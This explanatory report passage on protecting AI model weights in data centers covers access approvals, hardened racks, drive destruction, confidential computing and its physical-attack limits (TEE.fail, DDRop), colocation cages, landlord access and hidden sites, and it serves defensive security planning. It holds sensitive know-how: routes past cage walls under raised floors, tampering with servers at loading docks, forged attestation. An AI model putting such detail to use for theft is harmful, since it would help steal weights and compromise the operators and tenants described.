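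Adding more gates wouldn't do much to stop someone whose access was wrongly approved, because every gate would rely on the same approval. A broken lock, by contrast, affects only one door. The approver's decision matters more than the number of gates, and approvers may be busy, badly informed or dishonest.

A correct approval can also become outdated. AWS automatically revokes access when Amazon's human resources system records that an employee has left. A vendor's employee may not be in that system, so if the vendor fires him and doesn't tell AWS, his permission could last until it expires or a reviewer notices it. Microsoft removes access immediately when someone leaves or transfers, and reviews its access lists every quarter. If nobody records a transfer, an outdated permission could last up to three months, until the next review. Outside auditors also check samples of these lists, but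 a sample can miss a single bad entry.

Someone who can edit the access list doesn't need to invent a reason for access. To address this, AWS has separate teams run its access control and access monitoring systems, so that the people who grant access don't also control the evidence of its use. However, according to AWS's perimeter page, its Security Operations Centers both track access and revoke permissions, so it isn't clear how far the separation applies to door badges.

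The length of the list matters too, because an attacker could bribe, threaten or deceive anyone on it. Suppose each person independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping an attacker in a given year. The chance that at least one of them helps is about 1% for a list of 100 people and nearly 10% for a list of 1,000.

None of the three companies publishes how many people can enter its server floors. Google comes closest, saying that "very few" of its employees will ever gain access to a data center. The title of Wong's 2020 article puts the share who get to visit at 1%, which would be 1,000 people in a company of 100,000 employees. That figure covers employees who visit, rather than people with standing permission, and leaves out contractors, who may do much of the maintenance.

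The companies also don't publish how many access requests they deny. That figure would be hard to interpret alone, since a low denial rate could mean that staff make sensible requests or that managers approve everything. It would be more useful for a company to have testers submit access requests with false reasons, borrow badges or try to follow employees through doors, and then publish how often they succeeded. Microsoft's security teams already investigate the cause of each security event and write a report on it, so Microsoft probably has some of the data it would need.

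Operators can limit what an approved person does on the server floor. Microsoft prohibits anyone inside its data centers from logging in to Microsoft 365 infrastructure, including customer data. A technician can still physically reach the hardware, however, and the rule as written covers Microsoft 365 rather than servers that customers rent for AI. Some proposals for protecting model weights include a two-person rule, which would force a dishonest technician to find an accomplice. Google plans for attackers who already have legitimate access to the floor. The remaining physical protection against them is at the machines themselves, including locked racks.

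## Locked racks, hardened machines and destroyed drives

The building's doors cannot protect the data from an intruder or a dishonest technician who is already on the server floor. Google Cloud calls the area it still has to defend the "physical-to-logical space", which runs from arm's length of a machine in a rack to the software running on that machine. Google compares it to the space around a mobile phone, since owners hand over even a locked phone only to people with a good reason to hold it.

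Google uses three controls in this space: hardware hardening, anomalous event detection and system self-defense.

### Hardened machines and enclosed racks

Hardware hardening reduces the ways to tamper with a machine. In a conventional company data center, the racks are open, and anyone on the floor can plug a malware-carrying USB stick into a front port. Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks down the rest in firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the hardware. Where the hardware supports it, Google also helps keep unknown devices out of the system with attestation, a cryptographic check of a device's identity and the software it started with.

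Google also installs secure rack enclosures "in certain scenarios". These put a barrier between the machines and people walking past, and can trigger an alarm. Google doesn't publish how long an enclosure would resist someone with tools. Microsoft has locks on at least some racks, since its key rules allow for changing the lock on a single rack. AWS doesn't mention rack locks in its descriptions of its server rooms.

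In anomalous event detection, software on each machine reports login attempts, newly inserted devices and alarms from enclosures. This software sometimes runs on a separate miniature computer inside the machine. An attacker who altered the software could suppress its reports, so some machines have a hardware root of trust, a security component used to verify that the reporting software started up unaltered. Google designs its own chip for this, called Titan.

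### What happens when someone opens a rack

System self-defense acts on these reports automatically. In Google's example, a rack door alarm combined with a signal that someone has opened a machine's chassis, or case, might count as a high-risk event. Google's systems can then:

- shut down sensitive services on the exposed machines and wipe their sensitive data
- cut the rack off from the network
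- move the work to other machines, or even to another data center

The main advantage of a sensor-triggered wipe is speed. Suppose an intruder needs 60 seconds to get from the rack door to the data, and guards need 240 seconds to arrive. A five-second wipe would finish before the intruder reached the data, while the guards would arrive three minutes too late. But the wipe starts only if a sensor detects the intrusion.

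Google combines signals because a single signal often has an innocent cause. If a site had 10,000 enclosed racks and technicians opened each one once a month, there would be more than 300 door alarms a day. But an honest repair can also involve opening both the door and the chassis, so the system has to recognize expected repairs somehow, perhaps by moving work off a machine before the technician arrives. Google doesn't explain how it does this, so it isn't clear how well the system would work against a dishonest technician with a genuine repair order.

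Automatic wiping also trades availability for confidentiality. A faulty sensor, or a vandal who opens doors to set off alarms, could shut down a rack. This could be expensive during AI training, when many accelerators work together on one model and losing a rack may force the developer to restart from a checkpoint. Operators therefore have a reason to make the system less sensitive.

AWS's *Data Layer* describes a similar response much more briefly. AWS says its servers can alert employees to attempts to remove data, and that a server shuts off automatically "in the unlikely event of a breach". It doesn't specify what counts as an attempt or a breach. Microsoft's account of how it manages data center equipment doesn't describe an automatic response.

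### From failed drive to crusher room

Drives fail routinely in a large data center, so a technician carrying one away from a rack doesn't look suspicious. Operators need to record where each drive is and have a reliable way to make its data unreadable.

Google staff scan a drive's asset tag from installation to removal, according to Wong. If the drive fails a performance test, Google removes it from inventory and sends it to be erased. Software overwrites every bit with zeros, and authorized staff verify that no data remains. If they can't erase the drive, they store it securely until they can destroy it.

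Google destroys drives in what it calls the crusher room, the last of its six security layers. According to ServeTheHome, staff pass drives into the room through a two-way locker, so only people authorized to work there can reach them. The Register's *Google opens peephole on mystery data center practices* (2011) describes a steel piston punching through the center of each drive before a shredder cuts up the rest. More recently, Google Cloud wrote that sites either crush or shred drives, depending on their equipment.

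Google may be crushing fewer drives. Pescitelli (2025) announced in *The future of media sanitization at Google* that the company would start moving to cryptographic erasure in November 2025, which means deleting the keys to encrypted data instead of overwriting the data. At 250 megabytes a second, overwriting a 30-terabyte drive once takes about 33 hours. Deleting a key is much faster, and Google can then reuse the drive or recover its magnets.

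Under the new method, though, more drives may leave the building intact, with the encrypted data still on them. That data's security depends on Google having deleted every copy of the keys. Pescitelli writes that independent mechanisms verify the deletion, but doesn't describe them. He also doesn't say when the transition ends, so it isn't clear how many drives Google still crushes.

Microsoft gives more detail about custody of its drives. Two members of its data center operations team must supervise storage media whenever they are outside the secured area. Drives travel in locked containers with tamper-proof seals, and recipients check the contents against an inventory. Microsoft requires on-site destruction only for equipment with certain classifications. If a disk fails, Microsoft may instead erase it and return it to the manufacturer.

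Microsoft shredded two million hard disks in 2022, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is using AI-powered robots to help dismantle and destroy hard drives*. At that scale, losing track of even 1 in 100,000 would leave 20 disks missing in a year.

AWS classifies drives that store customer data as critical and keeps them under its control until it has securely decommissioned them. Like Google and Microsoft, it follows NIST's guidelines for erasing media. It doesn't specify which drives it destroys or whether it destroys them in the same building. Outside auditors may test how AWS disposes of media, so this promise has more independent support than most of the company's statements about its server rooms.

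When a customer deletes data, the drives that held it usually stay in service, and none of these steps begins. An Azure disk, for example, is a file that may be spread over several physical drives, as Podāns (2021) explained on a Microsoft forum. Google Cloud may take about 180 days to remove deleted data from all its systems, including backups. An AI developer that deletes an old checkpoint may therefore leave encrypted copies in the building for months. If the developer controls the encryption key, it can make those copies unreadable sooner by deleting the key.

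### Why a thief needs the key

Encryption at rest means that software scrambles data with a secret key before writing it to the drive, and nobody can read the data without that key. A typical 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values. A thief who tried a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10<sup>51</sup> years to try them all.

A thief who steals an encrypted drive can't read its data without the key. Google manages the keys for its default encryption in a central service, separate from the drives, but its cloud customers can choose to manage their own. AWS provides tools for encrypting stored data with keys the customer controls, so an AWS customer should check that encryption is turned on for every copy of its weights.

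If drives are soundly encrypted, destroying them is a second safeguard. A paper from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center hardware designs, calls the risk of leaks from encrypted drives "near zero" and notes that companies commonly destroy them anyway. Destruction still helps if someone made a mistake with the encryption or kept a copy of the key.

Encryption at rest protects data much less against someone who can use the key. A dishonest administrator might be able to request the key, and a running server may have already used it to unlock the data.

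### Weights in use

Model weights can stay encrypted on a drive, but to run the model, the server has to decrypt them and load them into an accelerator's memory. The accelerator multiplies the user's input by the weights, and today's commercial accelerators can only do this with unencrypted weights.

Model weights stay readable in the accelerator's memory. *CloakLM* explains that the accelerator reads them from memory on every pass through the model, and that encrypting this memory would slow every read too much. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, also describes data as unencrypted in the accelerator's memory and cores during computation.

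Confidential computing protects data along more of the path from the drive to the accelerator, using hardware to keep it encrypted or isolated from the host system during processing. A customer can run a protected virtual machine, a software-defined computer with its own memory, without trusting the cloud company's software or administrators. Intel offers this on its processors as TDX and AMD as SEV-SNP, and Nvidia extends the protection to its accelerators.

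| Where the weights are | Ordinary server | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drive | Encrypted, if encryption at rest is on | Same |
| Main memory | Often readable | Encrypted |
| Link from processor to accelerator | Usually readable | Encrypted |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Readable, but the hardware blocks unauthorized access |

The memory protection in the last row works against software that tries to read the weights. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the weights as protected both in accelerator memory and on the links, but *CloakLM* points out that someone who got around the access controls by probing the hardware would find the weights unencrypted.

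Traffic between chips and between machines also needs protection. *CloakLM* cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network exactly from traffic between the processor and the accelerator. Confidential computing encrypts this traffic, but most AI services run without it, according to *CloakLM*, partly because it adds roughly 10% to 20% to response times. Google encrypts most traffic between workloads in its data centers, but exempts some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside the building's security layers. Google doesn't say whether these include AI training.

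### What confidential computing leaves to the guards

Confidential computing has a large exception for physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the threat model trusts whoever hosts a running machine not to attack it physically. In a typical cloud, the host is the company whose software the customer is trying to avoid trusting. For Nvidia's accelerators, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) treats opening the chip package to probe its memory as out of scope. Such probing would take specialized skill and equipment, so a technician is unlikely to do it during a repair.

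Attacks on a server's main memory have proved much easier. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secrets from current Intel and AMD systems by observing traffic between the processor and memory. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also defeat the check that an accelerator is trustworthy, because Nvidia's protection relies on the processor's protected virtual machine. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack. Intel and AMD both considered physical attacks out of scope, and AMD had no plans to fix the weakness.

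*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from $159 worth of parts, that an attacker can install in a server in minutes. It makes the processor accept old encrypted data as current. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used it to read another customer's protected memory. They also forged the attestation report that a virtual machine uses to prove it is trustworthy. An optional, stronger TDX setting blocks the memory reading but not the forgery. Earlier attacks on this generation of memory could only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

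Neither TEE.fail nor DDRop took model weights out of an accelerator's memory. DDRop's attacker must also control the server's software, so a technician who installs the device needs that access or an accomplice who has it. Forged attestation is still a serious problem for AI developers, because a developer may send weights, or the key to them, only to machines that pass attestation. If an attacker's machine can pass, the developer may hand over the weights without anyone touching the accelerator.

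The DDRop attack requires physical access only once, to install a device, and the rest runs in software. Guards therefore have one chance to catch the installer. They may not get even that if someone plants the device during shipping, a possibility De Meulemeester and colleagues point out. The device would then arrive inside a server that staff were expecting and might never trigger a rack door alarm.

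*TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack in these ways. That is reasonable, but it means remote customers must again depend on guards they can't see. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that attestation reports contain no evidence that a site physically prevents such attacks. It proposes adding signed proof that the machine is in the cloud provider's own data center. This would expose a server that an attacker runs elsewhere, but it wouldn't help against a dishonest technician who works for the provider.

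### Can an intruder extract data from a machine?

Google Cloud claims that its systems defend themselves so that an attacker who gets physical access to a machine "can't extract any data" or move on to other machines.

The claim about other machines has more support. Google gives each server its own cryptographic identity, which it can revoke centrally. Only machines running the intended software can get the credentials needed to communicate on its production network. An attacker who controls one server would still need to get past these checks to reach another.

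The claim about data is probably close to true for a stranger who breaks into an enclosed rack. The drives hold encrypted fragments, and the alarms should trigger a wipe before the stranger can do much with the memory. The claim is less convincing for a technician whose repair the system expects, or for a device hidden in a server before delivery. Wiping a machine doesn't remove a hidden device, which could still be there when the machine returns to service with new data. Google checks the integrity of its machines and peripherals, but doesn't publish whether these checks would find a device like DDRop's.

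The research doesn't disprove Google's claim, because neither team reported testing its attack against Google's enclosures and alarms. Google is well aware of the problem, since one of the DDRop researchers works there. But it hasn't published a test that supports the claim, and it last updated the document containing the claim in May 2024, before either attack was public. "Can't" is too strong for a defense that depends on sensors, software and an accurate list of expected repairs.

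AWS similarly says its Nitro servers have no mechanism for anyone to log in or read a customer's memory. That claim covers access through the systems AWS built, but not through hardware an attacker attaches. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want shielded racks, and tamper protection around the parts of an accelerator where data is unencrypted.

### Whether AI racks have these controls

Google, Microsoft and AWS don't say whether they apply these controls to every rack of AI accelerators. Google doesn't list the "certain scenarios" in which it uses secure enclosures, and its example of self-defense covers ordinary workloads and doesn't mention accelerator memory. AWS and Microsoft don't mention accelerators when they describe server room security and equipment handling. All three may protect AI racks more heavily than other racks without publicizing it.

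A single unprotected rack could expose a model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fit in the memory of ten accelerators with 288 gigabytes each. Some racks now hold 72 accelerators, enough for seven copies.

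## Cages, private suites and shared spaces in colocation buildings

In a colocation building, the landlord runs the doors, guards and cameras, while the tenants own the servers. Every tenant has employees and contractors who may enter the building, so a person walking past one tenant's servers may work for another tenant. How well a tenant can keep such people away from its servers depends on how much space it rents and the terms it negotiates with the landlord.

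The rules of the colocation companies Equinix, Digital Realty, QTS and Cologix (which operates in the United States and Canada) show how this works. Most of these rules are contract terms, so they are good evidence of each side's rights but weaker evidence of how strictly guards enforce the rules.

### From a locked cabinet to a whole building

The smallest tenants rent a cabinet. Unlike an open rack, a cabinet has doors, side panels and a top cover, according to Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2025). Larger tenants put a cage around several cabinets or racks, rent a private suite, or take a whole building. The usual arrangements are:

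| Space | Who controls the lock | Who approves visitors | Who holds footage and entry logs | What the tenant still shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Landlord, or whoever knows the combination | Tenant | Landlord | The hall, its aisles and cable trays, and all building services |
| Cage | Landlord, unless the tenant installs its own system | Tenant | Landlord; the tenant may add cameras | The hall's air, sometimes the space under the floor, and all building services |
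| Private suite | Landlord, unless the tenant installs its own system | Tenant | Landlord; the tenant may add cameras | Corridors, loading dock, network room, power and cooling |
| Whole building | Depends on the lease | Depends on the lease | Whoever runs the security system | Outside power and fiber, and sometimes the landlord's technicians |

Tenants who rent only a cabinet have the fewest security options. In a shared hall, Equinix can fit a cabinet with a reader that takes a card and a PIN, but it doesn't allow any other access control system. Its preconfigured "Express" cabinets come with a combination lock that tenants can't replace with another type. Cameras cover the entrances and aisles, and a tenant can pay for a camera at the top of its cabinet that points straight down at anyone who opens it.

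A tenant with a private space can order stronger controls from Equinix. One is a two-person rule, which opens the door only if two authorized people present their credentials within a set time. Another is a reader that people must use before they can leave. Both are custom orders, so an AI developer can't assume a cage has them.

For whole buildings, Bishop and Kuschel (2026), in *Data Center Lease Considerations*, describe three ways to divide the work:

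- The landlord maintains everything except the tenant's property.
- The landlord maintains the structure, building systems and common areas, and the tenant maintains the space it occupies.
- The tenant takes on nearly all maintenance and operations, often to keep the landlord out once the building's shell is finished.

A tenant has the most control if it keeps the landlord out of its space, but it then needs people who can run a data center. Some tenants responsible for their own space hire an affiliate of the landlord to run it, which lets the landlord's people back in.

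### How a cage is built, and ways around it

Cages have mesh walls so that cooling air can pass through, but the mesh also lets people see in. Equinix's *How to Speak Like a Data Center Geek* (2013) compares them to zoo cages for this reason. Someone in the aisle may be able to recognize the equipment, read a label or push a thin tool through the mesh. A private suite has solid walls, which prevent all three.

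A cage's floor and ceiling can be weaker than its mesh. Many data halls have a raised floor, made of removable tiles above the concrete slab, with cables or cold air running underneath. Some also have a false ceiling with a similar space above. HPE, a computer company that resells space in Digital Realty's buildings, offers two types of cage in its *Service Description*. One reaches from the raised floor to the false ceiling, and the other from the concrete slab below to the one above.

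If a cage stops at the raised floor and the space below is deep enough, an intruder could lift a tile outside the cage, crawl under the mesh and come up inside. The space above a false ceiling may offer a similar route. A cage that runs from the floor slab to the ceiling slab closes both routes, although builders still have to leave openings for cables and pipes. In a hall with a high, open ceiling, a cage that doesn't reach the ceiling slab needs a mesh roof to stop someone with a ladder from climbing over the wall.

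Under QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations*, tenants can't lift floor tiles without permission, and QTS supervises any work they do underneath. Some QTS halls have a slab floor instead, which leaves no space to crawl through. A rule against lifting tiles works only if someone notices a violation. Equinix's standard cage camera faces the door, so it could miss an intruder who came up through the floor at the back. Tenants can pay for cameras that cover every row.

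A tenant that wants to apply the timely detection rule to its cage needs to know how long the mesh would resist bolt cutters and how soon guards would arrive. HPE's terms don't include either figure.

### Who can open the door

All four companies let the tenant decide who may enter its space, then check those people's identities and issue their badges. Once Cologix has set up access for a tenant's employee, that person can enter at any hour without notice, according to Cologix's *Policies & Procedures* (2023). Cologix doesn't accept access requests by email, and when someone makes one by phone, it calls back on the number on file. This makes it harder for an outsider to get a badge by impersonating a tenant.

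This division of duties fails if the tenant forgets to remove someone. Cologix disclaims liability when a former employee gets into a tenant's space because the tenant never canceled his badge. Cologix may remove badges unused for 12 months, and QTS disables them after 180 days of disuse. Neither limit would stop a technician who came back the week after being fired.

Landlords can usually get in as well. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report*, an audit report for 2023 that the internet domain name organization ICANN has posted online, covers 18 data centers in Germany. Digital Realty reserves the master keys there for emergencies and for its security, engineering and site management staff. If someone uses a master key to bypass a card reader, the system raises an alert. The alerts are useful, but the security staff who investigate them are one of the groups allowed to use the keys.

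An Equinix tenant can have all of Equinix's access devices removed from its cage and install its own system. The tenant is then responsible for everyone who enters, but Equinix can still go in during an emergency. If the tenant only adds a card reader to Equinix's system, it must give Equinix two cards, and it can't use its own biometric device. HPE's terms allow broader access, letting HPE and the landlord enter for "any legitimate business purpose", including checking that the tenant follows the rules and responding to law enforcement.

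The landlord has more rights if the tenant stops paying. Equinix's contract for US state, local and education customers lets it bar a non-paying tenant from entering or removing its equipment. If a tenant leaves equipment behind when the contract ends and Equinix can't return it, Equinix may sell it after 30 days' notice. An AI company that went bankrupt could lose control of its drives this way. Encryption would still protect any weights on them, unless the key was left in the same cage.

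### Who sees the footage and logs

The landlord usually holds the evidence of who entered. Digital Realty keeps video from its German sites for at least 90 days, but it doesn't give tenants footage or access logs unless an investigation requires it. It does offer each tenant customized reports that can include access events. A tenant can therefore probably get a list of the badges that opened its door, but can't routinely check the video to see who was carrying them.

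A tenant's own cameras give it a check on the landlord's staff. Without them, a guard who let someone into a cage might also be the one watching the only camera. Landlords restrict these cameras, partly for good reasons. Equinix reviews each request and lets the camera show only the tenant's own space, without recording sound. According to an Equinix forum post, the footage would contain Equinix employees' personal data, which the tenant would have a legal duty to protect. QTS may charge the tenant for materials that block the camera's view of other areas.

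A landlord and a tenant may both film the same space. Nexcess' *Video surveillance policy* (2026) tells the web hosting company's engineers to expect this in leased data centers, including in equipment halls and loading areas. An Equinix tenant that doesn't want the landlord filming inside its cage can pay to move the standard camera outside, but the landlord's guards then see less of what an intruder does.

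Under the government and education contract, Equinix notifies a tenant of any actual or attempted unauthorized entry to its space within 24 hours of discovering it, or as soon as practical. That may be soon enough to start an investigation, but a thief could already have left with a drive.

### The dock, the network room and the plant

A server spends time outside the tenant's cage before anyone installs it. At QTS, all equipment arrives through the receiving department, and tenants unpack it in a receiving or configuration area. If a tenant doesn't collect a delivery promptly, QTS may move it to a holding area, and QTS accepts no responsibility for losses. An attacker who reached a server there could fit a small device like DDRop's in minutes, out of sight of the tenant's cameras. QTS requires tenants to encrypt any data on equipment they ship to the building, which protects the data from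 a thief but doesn't prevent tampering with the hardware.

Cables also run out of the cage, through shared trays or under the floor, to the meet-me room, where tenants' networks connect to telecommunications carriers and to each other. The cable that joins two companies' equipment is called a cross-connect. QTS keeps tenants out of the meet-me room unless they lease space in it, and even then they need an escort. Under HPE's terms, only the landlord can install cross-connects, and it chooses their routes.

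These rules keep other tenants away from the cables, but the tenant still has to trust the building's operator with them. Equinix doesn't monitor cross-connects under its government and education contract, and Digital Realty's German audit report excludes its cross-connect services. A tenant should therefore assume that someone could tap its cables, and should encrypt everything it sends over them.

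The power and cooling plant is outside the cage too. Under HPE's terms, tenants need written approval from site managers to go on the roof or enter electrical and cooling areas. This protects tenants from each other, but it also keeps them from guarding equipment they depend on. For racks that produce a lot of heat, Digital Realty pipes chilled water from the building's plant to heat exchangers on the backs of the cabinets. Anyone who services these exchangers has to work within reach of the tenant's servers.

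### The landlord's technicians

Many tenants have no staff at the site and pay the landlord's technicians to work on their equipment, a service called remote hands. Under HPE's terms, technicians can press buttons, read displays and turn machines on or off, and the service may also include installation and maintenance. Equinix calls its version Smart Hands and limits it to physical and visual support, without access to customer data.

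That limit offers little protection against a dishonest technician, because attaching a device to a server is physical work. Equinix may also use contractors. Its government and education contract limits its liability for Smart Hands to the fee for that visit, though customers can still seek damages under fraud laws. The fee would be tiny compared with the value of a frontier model, so the tenant can't rely on the contract to cover the loss from a theft.

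Uptime Institute's *Technologies and strategies to reduce risk* (2023) reports that data center owners and operators find the "trusted threat" particularly challenging, meaning vendors, staff or visitors who misbehave. It also notes that many security incidents are accidents or casual rule-breaking. A tenant can reduce its exposure by sending its own technicians or by paying for an escort who stays. QTS sells both a "stay" escort, who remains with the tenant's visitor, and a "drop" escort, who walks the visitor to the tenant's space and then leaves them alone with the servers.

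### Hyperscalers and AI companies as tenants

Some frontier AI runs in buildings that neither its developer nor its cloud provider owns. Nearly all of CoreWeave's capacity is in colocation facilities, so a developer that rents accelerators from it will usually depend on both CoreWeave and its landlord for physical security. The cloud company's audit report may leave out the controls that the landlord operates.

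In third-party buildings, Google reduces its dependence on the landlord by adding its own security checks and controlling the network connections. This makes it much more secure than a tenant who relies on the landlord's badge reader, but its servers still depend on any power and cooling equipment that the landlord runs.

The public seldom learns which models run in which landlord's building. Bishop and Kuschel note that data center tenants often want to keep their identity confidential, and that some also try to stop the landlord from selling the property to one of the tenant's competitors. A clause restricting such sales doesn't necessarily stop a competitor from renting space nearby.

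### The hostile neighbor

In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant that has to obey Beijing's intelligence laws. The tenant, or a technician who visits regularly, could hide surveillance equipment nearby or replace a component with an altered one. Shah and Feldman consider the risk greatest overseas, where the United States has less oversight and American and Chinese firms compete for scarce space. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman built AI tools for several federal agencies.

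The landlords' rules support part of this argument. A hostile tenant can get badges without bribing anyone, because it chooses its own badge holders. QTS gives each customer 15 free badges, so 100 customers could have 1,500. At Equinix, which calls its data centers IBXs, a badge holder with guest privileges can sign in up to five guests at a time, according to the company's *Visiting an IBX*. The guests have to show identification and stay with their host, but the host may be working for the attacker.

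A tenant can also install its own equipment legitimately. Equinix doesn't monitor what customers' machines do, so a listening device in a neighboring tenant's cabinet might never trigger an alarm. It is much less clear what an attacker could learn from one. Shah and Feldman don't show that anyone could recover model weights from a nearby cabinet, amid the signals from hundreds of other machines. Tampering with the target hardware would be more useful, but the attacker would first have to get into the target's cage or cabinet.

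Shah and Feldman write that a tenant or technician could "easily" bypass keycard doors, cameras and access logs, but they don't support this with a test or a known theft. Their opening example is a Chinese-owned facility that US officials shut down in 2024. It was near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, and the officials feared surveillance of the base, not of another tenant. Equinix periodically stages mock intrusions at its sites without warning staff. Results from such tests would be better evidence of how easy the controls are to bypass.

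They also write that colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity, but give no source for either figure. The 90% figure counts buildings regardless of size, and they don't define "public". If they mean data centers that rent space to outside customers, most of them would be colocation almost by definition.

Shah and Feldman's figure of a fifth seems too low for all leased capacity. By Synergy Research Group's figures, hyperscalers alone lease about a fifth of the world's capacity (48% × 40% ≈ 19%). Shah and Feldman may have left out space leased to hyperscalers, or measured capacity differently. Neither of their figures measures how often American AI developers share a hall with Chinese companies.

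A hyperscaler that occupies a whole building has no other tenant in the next rack, so the argument applies best to a developer that rents a few cabinets or a cage, perhaps for a small cluster that runs a finished model near its users. Such a cluster can still hold a full copy of the weights.

Shah and Feldman recommend that companies handling frontier AI at least find out who their neighbors are. This is hard to do. Equinix treats its customer list as confidential, and QTS doesn't allow tenants to put their own names on the outside of cabinets, cages or suites. Even the landlord may not know everyone who uses the space. Cologix lets a tenant resell space, and it issues badges to the reseller's customers under the reseller's name.

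These rules also make it harder for spies to find their target. Equinix decides where in the building to put each customer under its government and education contract, so an attacker couldn't simply order the cage next door. But the target couldn't insist on a safe distance either. A developer that is worried about neighbors would do better to rent the whole hall than to ask for their names. (A US rule issued in January 2025, now effectively dead, would have required some companies to keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data.)

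### AWS's case for logical separation

AWS (2020), by contrast, argues in *Logical Separation on AWS* that software controls can match, and often exceed, the security of physically separate infrastructure. These controls include encryption, rules that limit what each user can do, and virtualization, which divides one server into several isolated virtual machines.

AWS's *Drivers for Physical Separation Requirements* lists remote exploitation, human error and insider threats among the most common ways attackers get in, and calls it a "general misunderstanding" that physical separation protects better against unauthorized access. An attacker with a stolen password can log in to a server in a private suite as easily as to one in a shared hall. A private suite also doesn't protect a storage folder that someone has exposed to the internet through a wrong setting.

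AWS's *Logical Separation Compared to Physical Separation* says the AWS cloud also gives customers detailed logs of activity across its services. A company that runs its own servers in a cage has to build such monitoring itself. If it does this badly, moving from AWS to the cage could make its data less secure.

AWS has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells space on shared servers. It now labels the paper as a historical reference that may be outdated. To address the US Defense Department's separation requirement, AWS itself kept some physical separation at the server level by combining virtualization and encryption with dedicated hardware.

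AWS and the two Lawfare writers are also describing different kinds of neighbors. AWS's cloud customers may share a server but can't physically reach it, whereas colocation tenants have separate servers in a hall where their technicians may use the same aisle. Shah and Feldman mix these two situations when they list flaws in virtualization software among the risks of colocation. Such a flaw can expose customers who share a server, but it doesn't give a colocation tenant a way into a neighbor's separate machine. Flaws in the building's shared cooling or management systems could still affect both tenants.

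The two kinds of separation therefore help against different attacks:

| Attack | Physical separation | Logical controls |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker logs in with a stolen password | Little help | Can block or limit the attack |
| A cloud customer exploits a flaw in virtualization software | Prevents it, if customers have separate servers | Help until someone finds a flaw |
| A neighboring tenant opens a rack | Delays him and may trigger an alarm | Protect encrypted drives, but not all data in use |
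| A landlord's technician installs a device during a repair | Helps only if the tenant keeps him out or watches him | May detect some devices |
| Someone taps a cross-connect | Little help once the cable leaves the cage | Encryption protects the traffic |
| A tenant's own administrator copies the weights | Little help | Can limit his permissions and record what he does |

AWS is probably right that most customers should address passwords, settings and permissions before physical barriers. The argument is weaker for model weights in use, because confidential computing doesn't fully protect them from someone with physical access. An AI developer in a colocation building needs both good logical controls and knowledge of who can reach its machines.

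## Hidden locations and what secrecy can still protect

Colocation landlords keep their customers' names confidential, which makes it harder for a spy to find a particular company's servers. Some hyperscalers also try to make their data centers hard to notice or identify. This secrecy can hinder an attacker only until he learns the location.

### What each company hides

AWS doesn't put its name on its data centers. According to *Infrastructure Description and Controls*, an AWS document that the company now labels as historical, AWS shares information about them only with employees and contractors who have a legitimate business need. Customers can choose the region where AWS stores their data, but that doesn't give them an address. Files.com, a file-sharing company that uses AWS, writes in *Physical Security* that AWS "won't even tell us where our own servers are physically located".

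A passerby can tell that a very large building behind a tall steel and concrete fence holds something valuable, even if its walls are plain enough to fit Microsoft's description of its data centers as "nondescript buildings".

Google was once secretive too, though not very successfully. *Google's Datacenters Come to Light* (Boulton, 2008) reported that outsiders had logged about three dozen of its data centers by 2008. In 2012, Google published photographs of half a dozen sites, according to SecurityWeek. Today it puts up signs at its property boundaries, and Google's *Discover where the internet lives* lists 36 US locations by town, county or region, 18 of them still in development. Google no longer hides the existence of its data centers, but it keeps their interiors private and doesn't offer public tours.

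### How outsiders find a data center

A large data center needs land, power and official approval, and obtaining each creates records. A developer can apply under an unfamiliar company name, but this hides the owner better than the project. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* gives the example of Wildcat LLC, which Meta used. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, also searched a Texas permit database and found 312 pages on OpenAI's Stargate project, listed under the name Longhorn Data Center.

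Air permits are especially useful for finding data centers because nearly all of them have backup diesel generators. Business Insider collected generator permits from every US state, traced the applicants to their parent companies, and found 1,240 sites (*American Data Centers*, 2025). A reporter at Oregon's public broadcaster used state permits to study 14 Amazon data centers along 30 miles of the Columbia River (OPB, *How we reported the story about emissions from data center generators*, 2026). Permits can also list a site's equipment. Permits for Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, cover 10 gas turbines and 62 backup generators (Floodlight, *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used*).

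Power companies and tax authorities also publish clues. The utility in Memphis released a satellite image marking two substations that serve Elon Musk's xAI. Researchers learned details of a data center called Goodnight, built by the developer Crusoe, from a tax agreement. Local reporters attend zoning meetings, and job ads for technicians may name the town where they will work.

Any one of these methods misses a lot. Kadoa's *Google Data Centers*, a tracker based on building permits and public facility records, lists only four Google sites in the United States. Kadoa warns that it can't detect leased colocation space or sites whose permits are in the name of a company it can't identify. An attacker looking for a developer's rented cage would have the same difficulty.

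### The 2018 AWS leak

On October 11, 2018, WikiLeaks published a 20-page internal Amazon document from late 2015. It listed the addresses of more than 100 data centers in nine countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Secret Amazon Data Center Gives Nod to Seinfeld*. One site in Manassas, Virginia, used the name Vandalay Industries, after a fictitious latex company in *Seinfeld*. Axios' *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations* (2018) described the document as "purported", and AWS declined to comment on it to Data Center Dynamics.

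The document would have helped an impostor as well as someone looking for an address. It listed contact names and phone numbers for many sites and showed which ones required special approval for deliveries and which were completely unmanned, according to TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see*. Someone posing as a courier would be much more convincing if they knew the cover name, the contact and the delivery rule.

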